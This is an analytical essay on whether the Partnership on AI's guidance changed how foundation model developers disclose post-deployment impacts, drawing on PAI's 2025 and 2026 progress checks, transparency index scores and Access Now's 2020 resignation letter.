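In a 2025 progress report that NIST later cited, Tanjaya and Pratt reviewed what developers disclose about a model's effects after release. They covered twelve American and European providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They divided the subject into 18 processes and rated 17 by how many of the twelve had adopted each one by November 2024.

| Rating | Providers that had adopted the process | Number of processes | Example |
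|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | Reporting incidents systematically to a third party |
| Low | 1–3, or partial adoption only | 8 | Publishing overall usage statistics |
| Medium | 4–6 | 4 | Disclosing outside researchers' access |
| High | 7–12 | 2 | Explaining how users can send feedback |

Eleven of the 17 processes were rated "none" or "low". The ratings don't measure quality, which Tanjaya and Pratt chose not to score, so a feedback form would count even if no one read the responses.

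Most providers explained how to send feedback and had announced staff or money for research on AI's effects on society. Tanjaya and Pratt found significant progress only where companies had business incentives, such as when they ask for feedback to use in training models. A company that wants free training data has a reason to collect feedback even without PAI's guidance.

The "none" rating for watermarks and other identifiers looks odd, since OpenAI and Meta had begun adding them to images by then. The rating is probably "none" because the process also requires a developer to track its identifiers to learn how people use the model.

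The check came thirteen months after PAI first released the guidance, which is little time for a large company to change its procedures. There was also no earlier measurement to compare it with.

Tanjaya and Pratt attribute the poor results partly to "finger-pointing". Organisations have not agreed who should document what, so each can say the job belongs to another. Although PAI mainly produces voluntary guidance, they also conclude that policymakers may have to write rules where companies' incentives conflict with the public interest.

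### The second check

PAI repeated the exercise in April 2026 with 13 providers. It dropped Inflection and the BigCode project and added Amazon and two Chinese companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek. According to Smith's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), Pratt and Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 documents and assessed 19 processes.

This time, PAI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) groups the processes into four practices and rates "practice leaders" separately from other developers. According to its summary, the leaders made significant progress on sharing usage information and moderate progress on the other three practices. Other developers made moderate progress on supporting research into social effects and on sharing user feedback, but limited progress on reporting incidents and policy violations. The summary rates their progress on sharing usage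 information as "Limited" in one place and "Moderate" in another. "Limited" fits better with PAI's overall finding that developers outside the leading group often lag.

These ratings describe progress over a year, whereas the earlier ones counted companies, so readers can't compare the two directly. PAI already had a usable scale and could have used it again to show which processes had moved up from "none".

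The public now has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs. But PAI still could not say how common harms and serious incidents are. Providers have warned about risks to entry-level workers, yet none has published research on the risks of abuse in their own labour supply chains. DeepMind said it had adopted PAI's advice on a closely related subject four years earlier.

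PAI found providers reporting only one kind of misuse, child sexual abuse material, which American law requires online providers to report when they become aware of it. The prevalence of other kinds of misuse is unknown. This pattern suggests that legal duties have done more than voluntary guidance to make companies report misuse.

### Reporting incidents to someone else

Incident reporting is a good test of the guidance, because it burdens a company and does little for its sales. In the guidance, PAI asks developers to contribute suitably anonymised data to shared projects that track incidents. PAI was the founding partner of one such project, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures that opened in 2020, three years before the guidance.

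By November 2024, none of the twelve providers that Tanjaya and Pratt reviewed was systematically reporting incidents to a third party. Between four and six were monitoring for abuse, and so collecting at least part of the information, but few shared even a summary of what they found.

They had practical reasons as well as selfish ones. Suppose a chatbot built by a small firm on a large company's model discriminates against a customer. The customer has to notice and tell the small firm, which has to confirm the problem and tell the model's developer, which may then have to investigate. Any of them may stay silent for fear of a lawsuit or bad publicity, and there is no agreed body to receive the report. Tanjaya and Pratt contrast this with American road safety, where a federal agency samples police crash reports and uses them to weigh the costs and benefits of new rules.

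The AI Incident Database has also been useful as a source of figures for Stanford's annual AI Index. It holds more than 1,000 reports, according to the Partnership on AI. ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford’s 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* reports that the database's figures show 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The increase could mean that AI is causing more harm, that more people are using it, or that people are reporting more of what goes wrong. Because the database depends on voluntary reports from users, its growth is not evidence that developers have become more open.

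In its 2026 summary, the Partnership on AI didn't rate third-party reporting separately. It found that companies voluntarily report some security incidents, publicly and privately, but often overlook broader harms to users and society. Software companies shared security flaws with one another long before PAI existed, so the security reporting probably continues that practice.

If developers start reporting more incidents, new laws are a more obvious explanation than PAI's guidance. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies whose models pose systemic risk to report serious incidents to the authorities. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Both requirements took effect between PAI's two checks. To claim a share of the credit, PAI would need to show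 that legislators took the idea from its work.

PAI's method would also miss much of this reporting, because it reviews what companies publish, while incident reports under the new laws go to officials. PAI complains that recent legislation and voluntary commitments increasingly focus on disclosure "behind closed doors". PAI is right that outsiders learn little from a confidential report, but a regulator that receives one can at least act on it.

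### Partners and outsiders

Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) lists seven of the 13 providers in the 2026 check as Partners: the Allen Institute for AI, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other six are Alibaba, Anthropic, Cohere, DeepSeek, Mistral and Stability AI. Baidu, the first Chinese company to join PAI, left in 2020.

PAI's summary of the 2026 check doesn't name the practice leaders, which limits any comparison based on this even split. The 2025 report is more specific about usage information, where Tanjaya and Pratt repeatedly cite Anthropic, which is not a Partner, as an example for others to build on. PAI had found no equally useful example among its own Partners. Anthropic had built a tool called Clio to analyse how people use Claude while protecting their privacy, and it published some of what it learned in its Economic Index.

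PAI may still have influenced Anthropic, since someone from the company sat on a PAI committee, and a comparison by membership would miss that.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, scored 13 companies out of 100 on how open they are about their main models. IBM, a founder of PAI, scored highest with 95. xAI and Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each, and neither is on PAI's list of Partners.

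The middle of the ranking is less favorable to PAI, because it includes all five of the Frontier Model Forum companies that the researchers scored. The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All except Anthropic are PAI Partners, so at least four Partners had middling scores. The researchers suspect that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little to gain from being very open, which would explain the scores without any influence from PAI.

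IBM's score has other explanations too. IBM sells mainly to businesses and develops open models, and both groups of companies scored above average. A bank that buys a model has to answer to its own regulators, so it will ask what went into the model, and IBM would have reason to write the answers down even without PAI.

Even a clear gap between Partners and outsiders wouldn't prove that joining PAI made companies more open, because more open companies may be more likely to join. It is also impossible to compare the founders' scores before and after joining, because Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta and Microsoft have been in PAI since 2016, years before the first index.

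The average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* was 40, down from 58 in 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* treats this as a decline in transparency. Some of the drop may be due to the 2025 index's new indicators and different set of companies, so it would be unfair to treat all of it as a failure of PAI's guidance. Still, PAI had been asking developers to publish more since 2023, and the index shows no sign that they were doing so.

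The Frontier Model Forum also makes it harder to credit PAI with changes in developers' conduct. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in July 2023, three months before PAI released the first version of its guidance. Three of the four were already PAI Partners, which suggests that they wanted something PAI did not offer. Forum members can work out safety practices with their competitors without civil society groups present. If several members adopt the same practice, they may well have agreed on it there.

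### What Access Now said when it left

The harshest public assessment of PAI's influence comes from Access Now, a former Partner that resigned in 2020 after about a year. Access Now wrote in its resignation letter that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies", or that PAI encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. It also saw a shrinking role for groups like itself.

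Access Now had seen PAI from the inside and had no obvious reason to flatter it. But a year is a short time for large companies to change, and the letter gives no examples of companies ignoring advice. The group also disagreed with PAI about what to aim for. It wanted an outright ban on technologies that allow mass surveillance, such as facial recognition, and human rights assessments instead of an approach based on ethics or risk. It accepted that PAI, whose members held "radically differing views", could not produce documents that matched this position. Access Now might therefore have been disappointed even if PAI had changed its members' conduct in many smaller ways.

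Other campaign groups stayed, including the ACLU and Article 19, which defends freedom of expression. They were still listed as Partners for 2025. Their staying is weak evidence in PAI's favour, since a group may remain just to hear what the companies are planning.

The letter also predates the Synthetic Media Framework and the Model Deployment Guidance. Some later evidence counts against Access Now's complaint, such as DeepMind's account of working with PAI on how to treat data workers. On frontier models, though, PAI's own checks support the complaint more than they refute it. When PAI asked companies to do something they had little commercial reason to do, such as report their incidents to outsiders, none of the twelve was doing it systematically a year later.

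PAI's difficulty is common. MSI Integrity, a nonprofit that examined forty multistakeholder initiatives, most in other industries, concluded in 2020 that such bodies can be good places for dialogue and learning but are not effective at holding companies to account. Some of these initiatives had stronger tools, including audits and certification. PAI has neither, so it would be surprising if it had done better.

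### The next attempt to measure progress

In July 2026, PAI announced two projects to address the shortage of evidence: the Global AI Progress Hub and the annual Measures of Progress report. The Hub will start with PAI's own Partners and later add other organisations, along with commitments that governments make at AI summits. A working group will guide the report's methods, and PAI says the group will include members from outside its network.

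Finlay said that the field lacked proof, which she defined as "a verified, shared baseline" of good practice. The announcement doesn't specify who will verify it. The Partnership on AI (2026) names two early contributors, BBC StoryWorks and a New America series on AI for middle powers, neither of which develops frontier models.

The Hub could also be a step backwards from what PAI already does. For its two progress reports, PAI's staff searched companies' publications for each practice themselves, so a company could not improve its rating by leaving out an awkward subject. Companies will choose what to submit to the Hub. The annual report would be more useful if PAI's staff kept checking for themselves, used the same scale every year and named the companies that had done nothing, though the last of these would be harder for a body with corporate funders.
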